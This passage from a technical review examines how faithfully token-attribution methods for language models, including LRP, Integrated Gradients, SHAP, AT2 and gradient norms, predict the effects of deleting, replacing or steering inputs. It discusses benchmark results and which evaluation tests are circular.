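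| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

The best approximation, CP-LRP on short sentences, had a correlation of only 0.52 with the leave-one-out effects. Integrated Gradients had essentially no correlation with them, and its deletion gap on IMDB was negative. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives one possible reason for such failures, which is that gradients can be close to zero at the input and along most of the path from the reference, even when a moderate change to the token would alter the output.

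On IMDB, the leave-one-out effects had less than half the deletion gap of either version of LRP. The five-token example showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. A long review usually expresses its opinion several times, so deleting one word changes little, and the leave-one-out effects are a poor guide to the order in which to delete many words. Weiqiu You's team similarly suggests that words in longer reviews are more correlated. Despite its larger deletion gap, LRP predicted the effects of single deletions on IMDB poorly, with a correlation of only about 0.25.

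Another weakness of LRP is that its scores can depend on the order in which a network multiplies its inputs, even when leave-one-out effects stay the same. Suppose a network multiplies the inputs 2, 3 and 4 to get 24, and LRP splits the score equally at each multiplication. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they are 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24 in both networks.

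### A password in a long prompt

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a short message in a long, unrelated text. In their main example, the message gives "Yin" as the password to an invented place called Hagazin, and a question at the end of the prompt asks for the password. After the model answered correctly, they scored every token's importance to the answer "Yin". They counted only the system prompt, the message and the question as relevant, then measured these tokens' share of the total score.

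Some of the results for Mistral 7B were:

| Score | Share on relevant tokens, 1,000-token prompt | Share on relevant tokens, 10,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Gradient×Input | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| TokenSHAP (sampled Shapley values) | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 45.3% | 15.4% |

In the 10,000-token prompts, the six existing methods tested placed between 94% and 99% of the score on irrelevant tokens. The paper's own method, Attention Bias Optimization, placed about 85% on them. It searches for the extra attention to each token that would make the answer most likely, with a penalty that keeps most of these additions small. The penalty encourages concentrated scores, which gives the method an advantage on this test.

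These figures seriously undermine reading the scores as shares of responsibility, but they are weaker evidence about how well the scores rank tokens. Only about 72 of the 10,000 tokens were relevant. If each of those scored 5 and each of the other 9,928 scored 1, every relevant token would rank above every irrelevant one, but the relevant tokens would still have just 3.5% of the total. TokenSHAP's 3.7% is about five times what equal scores would give, compared with about twice in the 1,000-token prompt. So relative to the average token, the relevant tokens scored higher in the longer prompt, even though their combined share was smaller.

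Zhang and colleagues also assume that the unrelated text had no effect on the answer. This assumption is reasonable for the model's choice of "Yin", but the text may have slightly changed the probability of that choice. Deleting a few of the unrelated paragraphs would show how much.

A second experiment supports the distinction between shares and ranking. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scored tokens from question-answering prompts and measured the accuracy of Qwen3-14B. With half of the tokens removed, accuracy was 79.6% for gradient norms, 81.2% for AT2 and 45.5% for equal scores. With 90% removed, it was 41.0%, 56.0% and 3.6% respectively. Gradient norms were good at identifying text that the model could do without, even though they had barely beaten equal scores in the password test.

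### Tests with real words as replacements

The experiments so far removed tokens, blanked them out or left the text alone. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, used fluent replacements, which bring the test closer to the strong claim. They masked the top-scored 10% of a text's tokens and used a second language model, trained for the purpose, to fill the gaps so that the text would get a different label. If the label didn't change, they masked another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. The better a method is at finding tokens that can change the prediction, the fewer tokens should need to be masked.

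For a version of Gemma-2b fine-tuned on each task, the average percentages with one of the editing models were:

| Score | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.4 | 31.0 | 42.6 |
| Erasure of one token | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| Gradient×Input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 |

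Gradient norms did best on film reviews, while Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP did no better than random scores. Gradient norms probably did well because they measure how much the output could change in any direction, and the editing model was free to look for a replacement that changed it. Scores relative to a zero vector instead measure how much each token contributes to the difference between the actual output and the output when zero vectors replace the tokens.

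The comparison also puts Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP at a disadvantage for technical reasons. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps for Integrated Gradients, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues found necessary. For both methods, they rescaled the scores for the two competing labels separately before subtracting one set from the other, which can change how the tokens rank. On news topics, every method was within about two points of random.

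They also measured how probable the altered texts were under the model. For the general-purpose version of Gemma, which was not fine-tuned on these tasks, replacing tokens with mask or unknown-word symbols made more than 90% of the texts less probable than nearly all of the originals. Erasing tokens did this to between 20% and 81% of texts, depending on which scores chose the tokens, and fluent replacements did it to between 1% and 11%. For the fine-tuned version, the figure was below 3% however the tokens were replaced or erased. The objection that tests use unnatural text is therefore much weaker for some models than for others.

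Even this test edits at least a tenth of the text at once. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced only one token in each of 5,000 neutral prompts, changing the highest-scored sentiment cue to the word "negative", and had Mistral 7B continue the text. The share of negative continuations rose from 53.6% to 80.2% with TokenSHAP, 69.3% with AT2 and 89.7% with Attention Bias Optimization. AT2 had done better than TokenSHAP in the password test, so the order of the methods again depended on the task.

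This experiment comes closest of these to testing the strong claim, since it replaces a single high-scored token with a real word. But it has no comparison with replacing a random token. The word "negative" might push the continuation towards negativity almost anywhere in a short prompt, so the results don't show how much of the change depended on which token was replaced.

### Shapley values of internal features

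In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared SHAP scores for internal features, rather than input tokens, with the effects of interventions inside GPT-2 Small. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained a simple classifier to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features and used SHAP to explain the classifier. Then they increased one feature at a time in GPT-2 (steering) and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

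Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP scores correlated with the size of the steering effects at 0.256. When the signs were included to test whether the scores predicted the direction of the effects, the correlation was −0.054, indistinguishable from zero.

The result for direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems. Each score was an average over 2,000 sentences. For a linear classifier, this average equals the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's average activity in those sentences and in the reference sentences. Both sets were random samples from the same dataset, so the difference is mostly sampling noise. A feature with a weight of +2 would score +0.02 if the averages were 0.50 and 0.49, and −0.02 if they were 0.49 and 0.50. The classifier's weights, which don't have this problem, had a correlation of 0.410 with the signed effects.

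SHAP scores for individual sentences are a fairer comparison with token scores. They predicted direction, but only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.144 when Xie and Al-Moubayed ablated the features active in each sentence. However, SHAP explained a sentiment classifier, while the experiment intervened on GPT-2, so the scores could describe the classifier perfectly and still fail to predict GPT-2's choice of words. Nguyen's rule for a fair test is to change only the tokens eligible for a score and to measure the same target score that the method explained. For internal features, this rule would require measuring the effect on the classifier.

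The study also tested SHAP on 100 pairs of sentences in which the researchers either added a clause expressing a sentiment or deleted the only sentiment word. They checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to the features whose activity had changed. A randomly chosen changed feature scored higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one about 79% of the time after an addition but only 52% of the time after a deletion, where chance is 50%. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that a score computed on the shortened sentence contains little information about features that were active only when the word was present.

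### Agreement between methods

Methods were already known to disagree before these studies. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite 2022 work by Neely and colleagues that found frequent inconsistencies, and conclude that no single method can serve as the standard for judging the others. When two methods rank the same tokens differently, at most one can be right about the effects of replacing one token at a time.

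Agreement between methods doesn't show that they are right. For a version of the sentiment classifier with a hidden layer, SHAP and two gradient-based scores correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but none correlated above 0.28 with the size of the steering effects. The five-token example shows how this can happen. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give nearly the same scores because both average over partial inputs, but both have a correlation of about −0.9 with the leave-one-out effects.

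### Which tests are circular

A test can favour a method because the two share a definition. Leave-one-out scores correlate perfectly with leave-one-out effects whatever the model does. AT2 has a similar advantage on tests that remove random groups of tokens, because it learns to predict the effects of such removals. Edin and colleagues cite critics who say removal tests are themselves attribution methods, so a good result may show only that two methods are similar.

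It is reasonable to judge gradients and Shapley values by how well they predict deletion effects if the goal is to know what deleting a token does. It is circular to use the same comparison to show that a deletion-based score is the best account of importance in general. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* avoids this circularity by defining faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions to within a stated margin, and the interventions must produce inputs like those the model saw in training. The paper argues that gradients fail the first condition because they measure the effects of tiny changes, which don't match the changes people have in mind, and that removal-based scores fail the second.

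The password test avoids circularity because the experimenters know where the answer is without deleting anything. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's fluent edits largely avoid it too, because none of the scores they compared is computed from such edits. Erasure did well on their test, though gradient norms did slightly better on film reviews. Random controls such as those in the ICE study reveal scores that fail even on a test that should favor them, but they don't remove the circularity.

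On this evidence, gradient norms are useful for finding places where an edit might change the output and text that the model can do without. Integrated Gradients did clearly better than random order on OLMoE but no better in the tests on BERT and Gemma. It is hard to say why, because the tests differed in kind, in the reference and in the number of steps. Sampled Shapley values were somewhat better than gradients at finding the password and also picked out effective words to replace, but KernelSHAP did no better than chance at finding sets of words to edit.

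Most of these experiments changed many tokens together, so they provide little evidence for or against the strong claim. Testing it requires replacing the top-scored token in each of many prompts with several real alternatives, doing the same for a randomly chosen token, and comparing how often the output changes. The leave-one-out comparison on BERT comes closest for single tokens, although it blocked words instead of replacing them. Its correlations ranged from about zero to 0.52.
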